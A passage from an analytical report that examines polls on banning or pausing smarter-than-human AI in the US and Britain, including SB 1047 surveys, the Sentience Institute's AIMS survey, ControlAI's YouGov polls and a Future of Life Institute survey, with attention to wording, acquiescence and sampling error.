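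| Sponsor and date | What respondents read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | Safety tests and liability, then arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 9 to 12 August | A new agency, fines for small startups and companies leaving the state | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with a critic of the bill, 13 and 14 September | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits, then arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

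The pollster Adam Rosenblatt ran the Chamber's survey of 1,005 likely voters. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the full wording. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that the bill could make small startups pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", with no argument for the bill afterwards.

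Garrison Lovely pointed out in The American Prospect that the bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, far more than a small startup would spend. The Chamber replied that its wording came directly from the bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, called the question a "push poll", meaning a poll designed to change people's minds rather than measure what they think. The Chamber's survey included a neutral option, which 26% chose, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because among people who took a side, 38% supported the bill in the Chamber's poll and 75% in the institute's July poll.

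The institute's July question was much fairer, though not perfectly neutral. Its toplines, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), show that the opponents' case came last and was longer, and that it warned of red tape, departing companies and harm to small developers. But respondents also read that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound less reasonable. The description of the bill mentioned "catastrophic harm" and "appropriate precautions" but left out the new regulator. When the institute asked about that regulator separately, 53% supported it, compared with 74% for safety measures in general.

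Much of the support was also tentative. In the first question, 59% supported the bill, but later in the survey only 47% said their representatives should vote for it. The share who were not sure rose from 22% to 38%.

After criticism of earlier polls on the bill, Colson wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. They published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. They told 1,018 likely voters about the state board and the lawsuits, and gave the opponents' argument that the bill would concentrate power in the industry and harm open-source AI, which others can download and modify. Support was 62%, so the omissions in July had probably not created the majority. When respondents were told that the supporters included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and that the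 critics included Nancy Pelosi, support was weaker, with 48% siding with the supporters and 33% with the critics.

The joint poll is the institute's best evidence against the charge of bias, because an opponent of the bill helped word the questions and most voters still supported it. But Colson and Ball wrote questions only about SB 1047 and related issues of AI regulation. The 63% support for preventing superintelligence comes from a questionnaire that the institute commissioned on its own.

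## The Sentience Institute's repeated survey on banning smarter-than-human AI

The Sentience Institute is a nonprofit research organisation that studies "digital minds", its term for computer systems that appear to reason, feel or act on their own. In 2021 it designed the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey to find out how American adults think such systems should be treated. The survey's method has changed much less over time than that of the AI Policy Institute's polls. The AI Policy Institute changed its pollster, its samples and some of its wording from one poll to the next, which makes it hard to tell whether opinion moved.

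The Sentience Institute added questions about stopping superhuman AI in a supplement to its survey in the summer of 2023, and has published figures on banning "smarter than human" AI only from that supplement. In every published wave, it has asked about a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering.

### Who takes part

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave, which surveyed 1,232 adults in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) published the second wave, of 1,169 adults in April and May 2023, under the same title. The supplement surveyed 1,099 people between May and July 2023, and the third wave surveyed another 1,099 in November and December 2024. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions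 a further wave and supplement in 2025, but the institute's report of February 2026 covers only the waves up to 2024.

The institute calls these samples nationally representative, but they come from opt-in panels run by Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other firms. Quotas and weights match them to the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The supplement's sample was so close to the census before weighting that its design effect was only 1.02, so the margin of error from chance alone is about 3 points.

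The institute publicly registers its questions and hypotheses before each wave. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have also put the answers from the first two waves and the supplement in an open archive. This is rare in polling on superhuman AI. Few pollsters asked about the subject before 2023. Campaigners and news organisations sponsor many of the polls, and they usually want questions about a current argument, which may need new wording a year later.

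### What the supplement found

Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, give the supplement's wording and explain how they counted the answers. The main results on stopping or slowing AI were these:

| Statement or question | Result | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Supports banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 63% agree | People with an opinion |
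| Supports a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI | 64% agree | People with an opinion |
| Supports public campaigns to slow AI development | 71% agree | People with an opinion |
| Supports government regulation that slows AI development | 71.0% agree | People with an opinion |
| Opposes government regulation that slows AI development | 37% agree | People with an opinion |
| A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% support | Everyone |
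| The pace of AI development | 48.9% too fast, 30% fine, 2.5% too slow, 19% not sure | Everyone |

The supplement used YouGov's original wording for the pause question and ran one to three months after YouGov's poll of 3 April, and support was 69% in both. This is evidence against the idea that support fell to 61% in YouGov's follow-up because news about the open letter had faded.

The 63% support for a ban is a share of the respondents who gave an opinion. Respondents read "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" and chose one of three degrees of agreement, one of three degrees of disagreement, or "no opinion". The institute counted any agreement as support, including "somewhat agree". In the 2021 wave, an average of about 15% of respondents gave no opinion on the survey's three technology bans. If the same share gave no opinion here,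 the 63% would be about 54% of all respondents. The 51% who supported a pause in Rethink Priorities' survey would have been 67% if counted the institute's way.

Many supporters also favored the ban only weakly. The average answer was 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint and 5 is "somewhat agree".

The question about pace shows that people agree with a statement more readily than they choose it from several options. About half the respondents chose "too fast", and nearly all the rest were content with the pace or not sure. Yet 71.0% of those with an opinion agreed with regulation that slows AI down, which is about 60% of all respondents if 15% had no opinion. On that assumption, at least one respondent in ten agreed with slowing AI development without saying that it was going too fast.

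It is also unclear what people wanted to ban. The institute deliberately left "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" undefined, and 34% of respondents thought artificial general intelligence already existed, while 24% thought superintelligence did. Someone who believed in 2023 that superintelligence already existed may have been thinking of ChatGPT.

### Agreeing with both sides

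Agreement with a statement always raises the suspicion of acquiescence, and the institute included a way to check. Respondents rated "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and, separately, the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support". If everyone had answered consistently, the two shares in agreement would have added up to 100% at most. They add up to 108%:

71% + 37% − 100% = 8%

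So at least about 8% of people with an opinion agreed with both statements (the figure is approximate because slightly different people may have had no opinion on each). If nobody disagreed with both, 63% consistently supported such regulation, 29% consistently opposed it and 8% contradicted themselves. Splitting the 8% evenly between the two sides gives 67% in support, 4 points below the published figure.

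The average scores show the same pattern. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 4.90 for the supporting statement and 3.40 for the opposing one. Consistent answers would add up to 8, because a person who gives one statement a 6 should give its opposite a 2. The averages add up to 8.30, so the tendency to agree raised each score by about 0.15 points.

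Some of these respondents may have misread a sentence that differed by one word. The survey included an attention check, but the required answer was "Agree", so anyone who agreed with every statement would have passed.

The institute did not ask a reversed version of its question about banning smarter-than-human AI. If the tendency to agree inflated that result by the same 4 points, support would fall from 63% to 59% of people with an opinion. Since 15% had no opinion, about 50% of all respondents would favour the ban and 35% would oppose it. Supporters would still clearly outnumber opponents, but they might no longer be a majority.

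### Change between waves

The statement about sentient AI, "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", has had the same wording throughout. The 2024 figures come from Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. They put the third wave's questions to a second sample, drawn from Prolific, the online pool that Rethink Priorities had used.

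| Survey | Respondents | Support for banning sentient AI, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Main survey, late 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
| Main survey, spring 2023 | 1,169 | 62% |
| Supplement, summer 2023 | 1,099 | 69% |
| Main survey, late 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |
| Prolific sample, late 2024 | 1,510 | 57% |

In the main survey, support rose by 4 points twice. Either increase could be due to chance, since the margin of error for a change is about 4.5 points, but the total increase of 8 points probably isn't. A majority already wanted this ban before ChatGPT made AI a daily news story. Opinion on AI more generally changed little between the first two waves. Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 results from 2021 and 2023 and found statistically significant changes in nine, including a rise in how threatening people found AI.

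The supplement breaks the pattern, with support for the same ban 7 points higher than in the main survey a few weeks earlier. That is a larger difference than chance would usually produce. The main survey was largely about how people should treat sentient AI, with statements about respect, torture and legal rights. In the supplement, the question about the ban followed questions on extinction, safety and trust in AI companies. News during those weeks may have contributed, but the surrounding questions are the more obvious cause. Pauketat and colleagues reused items from the main survey to compare answers given in a moral context with answers given in a context of risk.

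This matters for the 63% support for banning smarter-than-human AI, which also comes from the supplement. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the supplement's focus on risk and safety may have steered respondents. Support could well have been several points lower in a questionnaire on another subject.

The choice of panel made an even bigger difference. In late 2024, support for banning sentient AI was 9 points lower on Prolific than in the main sample, although both groups answered the same questions in the same two months. Among Prolific respondents, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the main sample. They were also more liberal and less religious. But the demographic traits and experience of AI that Pauketat and colleagues measured explained less than 8% of the gap between the samples in average support for three technology bans, so weighting by those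 traits would have left most of that gap.

Both samples are opt-in, so neither is certain to be accurate. But the gap between them suggests one reason Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause in April 2023 than YouGov did. Its use of Prolific may have mattered more than its more neutral wording.

### Which beliefs go with support

Bullock and colleagues used the supplement's data to study who wants to slow AI and who wants bans. They measured support for slowing AI by averaging three answers, one about public campaigns and two about opposed statements on regulation, with the second reversed. They measured support for bans by averaging the answers about banning smarter-than-human AI, large data centres and sentient AI. They then estimated how each score varied with each of people's beliefs, holding their other beliefs and demographic traits constant.

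The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. An effect of 0.5 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on a belief tend to score half a standard deviation higher on support.

| Belief | Effect on support for slowing | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| AI technologies can be trusted | −0.18 | −0.16 |
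| AI companies can be trusted | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Government can be trusted to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |

Perceived danger was by far the strongest predictor of support for banning or slowing AI. On the survey's seven-point scales, people who rated the danger 1.6 points higher tended to rate their support for bans about one point higher. Demographic traits and familiarity with AI explained only 6% to 8% of the differences in support between people. Adding trust raised this to 20% for bans and 28% for slowing, and adding perceived danger raised it to 46% for both.

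Acquiescence probably exaggerates the effect of perceived danger. People who agree with most statements will agree both that AI may harm future generations and that governments should ban it, which makes the two beliefs look more closely linked than they are. Unlike the score for slowing, the score for bans has no reversed statement to offset some of this, which may partly explain why danger appears to matter more for bans.

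The finding on trust in government is also weaker than it looks. On its own, trust in government had almost no relationship with support for bans (a correlation of −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). It was associated with more support only when trust in companies and in AI was held constant. People who trust the government tend to trust the companies too, and those who trust companies are generally less supportive of restrictions. None of these results shows cause and effect, since someone might decide that AI should be banned and then find it more threatening.

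Bullock and colleagues did not include how much of a mind people see in language models such as ChatGPT. In their report on the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw more of a mind in these models perceived less threat and were less likely to support bans on sentient AI and on combining humans with machines. The 14 capacities in their measure included being friendly with humans and upholding human values, so a high score partly reflected a good opinion of AI.

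### Other technologies people would ban

A ban on smarter-than-human AI was the least popular of the five bans in the supplement. Among people with an opinion, 63% supported a global ban on it, compared with 64% for the large data centres, 69% for sentient AI, 71% for AI-enhanced humans and 72% for robot-human hybrids. This suggests that superhuman AI did not worry people more than other imagined technologies. In a separate question, 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers.

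People who favoured a ban on smarter-than-human AI also tended to favour the bans on data centres and sentient AI, so many respondents evidently disliked all of these technologies. The three answers were linked closely enough that Bullock and colleagues treated them as one attitude. Their results therefore can't show how opponents of superhuman AI differ from opponents of sentient AI.

People may have different reasons for supporting each ban. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium on sentient AI to spare it from suffering, but this was probably not the main motive of the survey's respondents. People who favoured the bans on sentient AI, enhanced humans and hybrids tended to show less concern than others for how AI is treated.

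The wording of the bans on hybrids and enhanced humans was also broad. Read literally, a ban on "AI-enhanced humans" might take away a deaf person's AI-powered hearing aid, and it is unlikely that 71% of respondents wanted that. Respondents may have been thinking of cyborgs in films.

Respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI and a ban on data centres, a concrete means of enforcing it, almost equally. This result is harder to interpret, because voters in the AI Policy Institute's polls were more willing to endorse preventing superintelligence than to accept a legally enforced pause. Perhaps respondents had thought about what a ban would require, or perhaps the two statements sounded similar enough to get the same answer.

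A question about banning a more familiar kind of AI, such as AI that reads X-rays, would have been a useful comparison. If half the respondents had supported that ban too, the 63% support for banning superhuman AI would mean much less. Responses to the reversed statement about regulation suggest that people's tendency to agree with any statement adds only a few points, so most of the support for these bans probably reflects real unease, though it extends well beyond machines smarter than people.

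## ControlAI's YouGov poll of British adults, January 2025

In January 2025, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for binding rules on superhuman AI, commissioned YouGov to ask UK adults about prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. The poll also covered narrower bans on AI that can improve itself or escape its developers' control. The Sentience Institute asked Americans about several sweeping bans but no narrower ones.

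ControlAI gave the results to TIME, which published them on 6 February 2025, the week before political leaders and technology executives met in Paris to discuss AI. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 16 British lawmakers from both main parties signed a statement that accompanied the poll. The lawmakers wrote that specialised AI helps science, medicine and economic growth, while superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security". They wanted the Labour government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Labour had made that promise before the 2024 election and then repeatedly delayed the bill. In January, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had announced that AI would be "mainlined into the veins" of the nation.

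ControlAI was therefore using the poll to press the government on a specific law. Its executive director, Andrea Miotti, told TIME that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe". This condition makes his position milder than the prohibition that most respondents supported.

### The results and the missing tables

YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. The margin of error from chance alone is about 2 points. These are the main figures from ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) and from TIME's report:

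| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Requiring developers to prove that AI is safe before release | 87% |
| Prohibiting AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Making the government's AI Safety Institute a regulator | 74% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| Licensing AI developers | 71% |
| Prohibiting AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
| Prohibiting smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

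ControlAI's page paraphrases the questions and leaves out the shares who were opposed or unsure. YouGov's tables would show the exact wording and these shares, but no copy seems to be available online. A 60% majority supported the ban, but without the tables it is unclear whether supporters outnumbered opponents by three to two, as they would if everyone else opposed it, or by a wider margin such as three to one.

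The missing wording also makes the results harder to interpret. TIME describes the 87% as support for proof of safety before release, while ControlAI describes it as support for "a safety regime for AI development". A rule about release would let a company build superhuman AI and use it internally, which a rule about development might prevent. "Halting the quick development of superintelligence" could mean stopping development or only slowing it.

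ControlAI also reports, without giving percentages, that respondents "consistently and decisively" preferred a government-supervised framework to the current unregulated approach. It describes the framework as "designed to prevent potential dangers". If respondents read the same description, they were told the framework's intended benefit but none of its possible drawbacks.

### Why the ban on smarter AI came last

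Support was 75% for prohibiting AI that can escape, 63% for AI that can improve itself, and 60% for AI that is smarter than humans. The three questions probably had the same form, so respondents' tendency to agree should have raised all three figures by similar amounts. The order of the figures is therefore better evidence of public opinion than the percentages.

Escaping is harmful by description, since an AI that breaks out of the computers its developers run it on has already defied them. Few people would expect to lose anything if the law forbade that. Self-improvement is more ambiguous, because it could lead to better software as well as a loss of control. Being smarter than humans is purely a capability, and people can imagine wanting an AI that has it. Ruth, the pharmacist who hopes for a cure for her father's Parkinson's disease, would ban AI that escapes but not AI that is cleverer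 than any neurologist. At least 15% of respondents likewise supported a ban on AI that escapes but not one on AI smarter than humans, since 75% supported the first and only 60% the second.

The smaller gap, between 63% and 60%, needs more caution. The same people answered both questions, so the margin of error depends on how many of them supported one ban but not the other:

margin for a difference = 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

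Here a is the share who supported only the first ban, b is the share who supported only the second, and n is the number of respondents. If a was 10% and b was 7%, the margin is 1.7 points, or about 2 points with weights as uneven as those in YouGov's American poll of June 2023. ControlAI published rounded figures, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points. People may have been slightly more willing to ban self-improvement, but the difference is too small to support much of an explanation. The 12-point gap between escape and self-improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

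The ban on smarter-than-human AI was the least popular of the three, but a majority still supported it. Many respondents would evidently forbid superhuman AI without being told that it would misbehave. Some may have assumed that it would, but the published results don't show how many.

### Nearly the same result in October 2023

YouGov had also polled British adults for ControlAI on 18 and 19 October 2023, shortly before the British government's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 74% wanted policy to prevent AI from "rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities", and that 60% wanted policy to "outright prevent" superhuman AI rather than just delay it. In January 2025 the figures were 73% and 60%. ControlAI doesn't give the exact wording for either year, so the questions may have differed,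 but nothing suggests a large change in opinion.

In both years, support was 13 or 14 points higher when the question was about speed. At least 13% of respondents therefore objected to superhuman AI arriving quickly but did not want to rule it out.

In the 2023 poll, 60% also supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI, while 57% supported slowing the increase in AI capabilities and 24% opposed it. Slowing down was no more popular than the ban, although it is a milder measure. It would affect all AI, including products people already use, while the treaty would affect only superhuman AI. Similarly, more American voters supported preventing superintelligence than supported a legally enforced pause, but those results came from two separate polls, whereas ControlAI asked the same people both questions.

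Support for the treaty was 60% among people who had voted to remain in the European Union and 69% among those who had voted to leave. ControlAI took this as a sign that the proposal did not divide people along political lines, although one might expect a treaty to appeal less to Leave voters. Since overall support was also 60%, it must have been lower among people who had voted for neither side, including everyone too young to vote in 2016. This fits the American finding that younger people were less keen on a pause.

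ControlAI writes in its release that 12% had "much or little trust" in technology executives to act in the public interest, but also that about 80% of each main party's voters had "little to no trust" in them. Both categories include "little" trust, so the description of the 12% cannot be literally correct, and readers need the tables to interpret it. TIME reported in 2025 that 9% trusted the executives.

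### What other sponsors found

The best check on ControlAI's poll is a survey conducted with a partner that wants more AI and had no reason to want a result showing opposition to superintelligence. The firm Public First surveyed UK adults in spring 2024 with the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the think tank ITIF. In its foreword to Public First's *What does the public think about AI? UK, 2024*, the Center looks forward to "widespread AI deployment". Only 21% of respondents thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, while 51% called it a bad idea and 60% called it dangerous.

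Even so, fewer people called creating superhuman AI a bad idea in Public First's poll (51%) than supported a ban in ControlAI's (60%). The ban should have had less support, because anyone who wants one should also think that creating superhuman AI is a bad idea. Opinion may have hardened in the eight months or so between the polls, but the form of the question more likely explains the difference. Public First reported both favourable and unfavourable judgements of superintelligence, whereas ControlAI's respondents seem to have said whether they supported each restriction.

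ControlAI also found more support than Public First for two policies that both polls covered. Monitoring large computing clusters had 76% support in ControlAI's poll, while keeping track of data centres and advanced chips had 63% in Public First's. Holding companies accountable for harm had 82% support in ControlAI's poll, while making them legally liable had 70% in Public First's. Public First let people answer that a policy was unnecessary now but might be needed later. Some weaker supporters would have chosen that answer, and ControlAI's percentages probably include many such people.

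In the same survey, Public First found that 40% wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, 35% wanted to keep to about the current pace and 10% wanted to accelerate it. When asked about banning new research into AI, 17% wanted a ban now and 40% thought it a bad idea, though about half were open to one at some point. A year earlier, in March 2023, Public First asked 2,003 UK adults about such a ban without offering the option of acting later, and 20% called it a good idea. In that earlier poll, 42% wanted the government to spend more on AI research.

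The Sentience Institute's survey left open whether people would support a ban on almost any AI. Polling in Britain suggests that people there would not. About a fifth supported a ban on AI research in Public First's poll, while 60% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in ControlAI's. The two polls asked different questions, but differences in question form moved other answers by 9 to 13 points, so they can hardly explain a gap of 40 points.

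Two probability-based surveys also found the public cautious about AI, which suggests that this caution isn't a product of opt-in panels. NatCen, a British social research organisation, surveyed a randomly recruited panel in October and November 2024 and found that 72% supported laws regulating AI. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster, commissioned a survey of 3,727 adults on Ipsos's KnowledgePanel in May and June 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's notes on the report. Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* reports the main result, that 38% saw AI mainly as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. But these questions were about AI in general, so they can't confirm the 60%.

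More recent British polls have also mostly been about existing AI or its effects on work. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people were worried about the economic impact of AI and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. The firm Opinium surveyed the 2,000 respondents, aged 16 and over, for the university that April.

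Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* seems to contradict ControlAI by stating that the country "isn't asking anyone to stop". It draws on a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, carried out with the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, to find language about AI that appeals across parties. The accompanying report, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, separates findings from strategic judgements, and the remark about stopping reads more like a judgement. It may still be correct about AI as a whole, but someone who wants the health service to use AI can also want superhuman AI prohibited.

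### Britain and the United States

Public First's 2024 polls allow the fairest comparison between the two countries, because the same firm asked both publics the same questions at about the same time. ITIF's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) gives the American sample as more than 2,000 adults. Public First published these American results alongside its British ones:

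| Answer | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a superintelligence is a good idea | 21% | 23% |
| Did not know that leading AI companies were trying to create one | 40% | 44% |
| Superintelligence has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within 100 years | 24% | 22% |
| Ban new AI research now | 17% | 22% |
| Banning new AI research is a bad idea | 40% | 35% |
| Stay at the technological frontier | 39% | 43% |
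| Develop AI responsibly, even if countries like China take the lead | 43% | 35% |

With 2,000 people polled in each country, the margin of error for a difference between the two is about 2.5 points for answers near 20% and 3 points for answers near 40%, before weighting. The two countries' answers on superintelligence were too close to show a real difference.

British and American respondents differed more on competition with China. Britons preferred responsible development by 4 points, while Americans preferred staying at the frontier by 8. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so Americans were deciding whether to give up a lead that Britons would still have to chase. But Americans were somewhat more willing to ban new AI research, so neither country was more cautious on every question.

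ControlAI's results are harder to compare with American ones. The closest match is between two YouGov polls that asked similar questions about six weeks apart in the autumn of 2023. 60% of Britons wanted policy to prevent superhuman AI outright, and 63% of American voters polled for the AI Policy Institute wanted regulation to prevent it. The 3-point gap doesn't show that the two countries differ, especially as ControlAI's release gives no sample size.

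The other pairs of figures are close but not comparable. The Sentience Institute's 63% for a ban leaves out Americans with no opinion. The Future of Life Institute's 64%, from late 2025, combines Americans who would never allow superhuman AI with others who would accept it once it was proven safe. In 2023, 57% of Britons wanted to slow the growth of AI capabilities and 57% of Americans supported the pause in YouGov's plainly worded question, but that pause was for six months and applied to "some kinds" of AI.

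Perrigo wrote that the British results mirrored recent American surveys, and both publics did want more restrictions than their governments had imposed. But when the AI Policy Institute asked Americans in January 2025 to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and safety rules, only 20% chose the ban. ControlAI's respondents could support both, and at least 47% did, since 60% supported the ban and 87% supported requiring proof of safety. It is unknown how many would have chosen the ban if they could pick only one.

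## The Future of Life Institute's survey of American adults, autumn 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a public call for a prohibition on superintelligence and released the results of a survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents could choose among several positions, from never building superhuman AI to building it as fast as possible, so the results distinguish those who would rule it out for good from those who would wait for proof of safety. ControlAI's published figures for Britain give only the share who supported a ban.

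The press release, which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, gives the text of the *Statement on Superintelligence*. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories at its launch, and the count on its website has since passed 71,000.

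The signatories described the proposal in different ways. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The statement made public buy-in one of two conditions for lifting the prohibition, so the survey became part of the institute's argument. If most people reject superintelligence, that condition is unmet. The institute therefore had a clear interest in finding little support.

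### How the survey worked

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and strategic communications firm, carried out the survey from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The firm reached people by text message and through a panel, had them answer online, and weighted the results to match the national population. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) states that all respondents were "randomly selected" and gives a margin of error of 2.2 points.

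The reported margin of error is what the simple formula gives for 2,000 people, so it doesn't account for weighting. Selecting people at random from a panel also doesn't make the panel a random sample of the country, and people who answer a survey by text message may differ from the many who ignore it. The margin is best read with the same caution as one reported for an opt-in poll.

The Future of Life Institute published its own account of the survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three days before the launch. The institute described the survey as, to its knowledge, the first large public one on American attitudes to developing such systems. The AI Policy Institute and the Sentience Institute had both asked Americans about stopping superhuman AI in 2023, though in less detail.

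### What respondents read first

Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish, treating patients or teaching a university course. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. These definitions make the answers easier to interpret than those to the Sentience Institute's survey, which did not define its terms.

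Each description ended with a sentence on the controversy. For expert-level AI, supporters expected "many benefits" and critics warned of "significant risks". For superhuman AI, the wording was "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Both sentences presented the two sides evenly, whereas YouGov's original question about a pause had presented only one side.

The rest of the text on superhuman AI was less balanced. Respondents read that, according to many AI researchers, superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI quickly, "potentially within months or even weeks", because the systems could speed up their own improvement. Many researchers do believe this could happen, but respondents did not learn that others expect a slower transition. A change that takes weeks would leave governments almost no time to react, so respondents who accepted the claim had a reason to oppose superhuman AI that the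 definition alone did not give them.

The claim may not have had much effect. Bryson Gillette found that few respondents expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI, so the rest had apparently either not believed the claim or forgotten it.

The list of abilities included scientific discoveries far beyond human reach and better coordination of global shipping, but also self-improvement and planning that can "outmaneuver human organizations", for example in a military campaign. Somebody who objected only to self-improving AI would therefore have counted as an opponent of superhuman AI.

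In Bryson Gillette's report, the question about whether to develop superhuman AI comes after ratings of six benefits and six risks, including human extinction. If respondents answered in that order, they had already considered both sides, so their answers may differ from the views they held before the survey.

### Never, or not yet

Respondents gave a position on each kind of AI. Bryson Gillette grouped them into people who were "not bought in" to development under current conditions, people who were "ambiguous" and people who were "bought in". These are the results, with the first group divided into its two parts:

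| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is controllable and safe | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
| Remainder | 4% | 4% |

Bryson Gillette's own summary puts the share who accepted expert-level AI at "just under 1-in-10", but its tables have 17%.

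The institute's headline figure for superhuman AI, 64%, combines the 30% of respondents who ruled it out for good with the 34% who would allow it only after confirmation. Both groups would stop companies from building it today, so combining them makes sense as a measure of current opposition, but less so as a measure of views about the future. At least half of respondents would accept superhuman AI at some point, counting the 34% who would allow it after confirmation and the 16% who would allow it now.

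The institute's summary of the survey correctly describes the 64% as people who want either proof of safety first or no superhuman AI at all. The press release leaves out the second group, which makes up nearly half of the 64%, and says only that the 64% think nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Nolan (2025) gave Fortune readers much the same version in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports both the 64% and the share who said never. Transformer's publisher discloses that it receives donations from the institute.

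Ruth, the pharmacist, would have been among the 34%, and her neighbour among the 30%. If the survey had asked only whether people supported or opposed building superhuman AI now, the two would have been counted in the same group.

The 34% who chose the conditional answer may not agree among themselves either. Some may want only a short delay because they expect engineers to prove a system safe within five years, while others may think such proof is impossible, which amounts to wanting a permanent ban, but have picked the conditional answer because it sounded more reasonable. Much also depends on who would confirm that a system was safe. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second and the companies themselves fourth. But one adult in five trusted nobody for guidance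 on AI safety, so no announcement that a system was safe would satisfy them. Opponents of superhuman AI were the most likely to feel this way.

Under current conditions, 64% of respondents opposed building superhuman AI and 57% opposed building expert-level AI, a gap of 7 points. The gap was larger, at 13 points, between the shares who would never allow each kind of AI. The same people answered both questions, so at least 13% would never allow superhuman AI but did not say the same of AI that only matches human experts.

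### A second figure of 64%

In a separate set of questions, respondents rated several approaches to developing advanced AI, from strong support to strong opposition. Sixty-four percent supported an "immediate pause" until developers had proved the technology safe. This figure is easy to confuse with the first 64%.

The two results are not the same measurement, and they need not describe the same people. If 64% of a sample hold one view and 64% hold another, the smallest possible overlap is 28%:

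64% + 64% − 100% = 28%

The real overlap must be much larger than that, because anyone who wants proof before building has good reason to support a pause until there is proof. However, the first figure concerns superhuman AI, while the second concerns "advanced AI", which also covered expert-level systems. Respondents also chose one position for the first figure but judged a proposal on its own for the second.

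The second figure is close to Verasight's earlier finding that 67% favoured a pause until stronger regulations were in place. In both surveys, respondents could support the pause without giving up any alternative.

### Support for approaches that conflict

The most popular approach was "slow, heavily regulated" development, which 73% supported and 12% opposed. About as many supported regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. Regulation like that of software came third. Bryson Gillette ranked it above the immediate pause, so at least 64% must have supported it.

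That result is hard to reconcile with the other two. Regulators must approve medicines before they are sold, while most software is sold without any government test, and its makers fix faults afterwards. Yet at least 37% of respondents supported both models, since 73% and 64% add up to 137%. By the same arithmetic, at least 28% supported both software-style regulation and an immediate pause.

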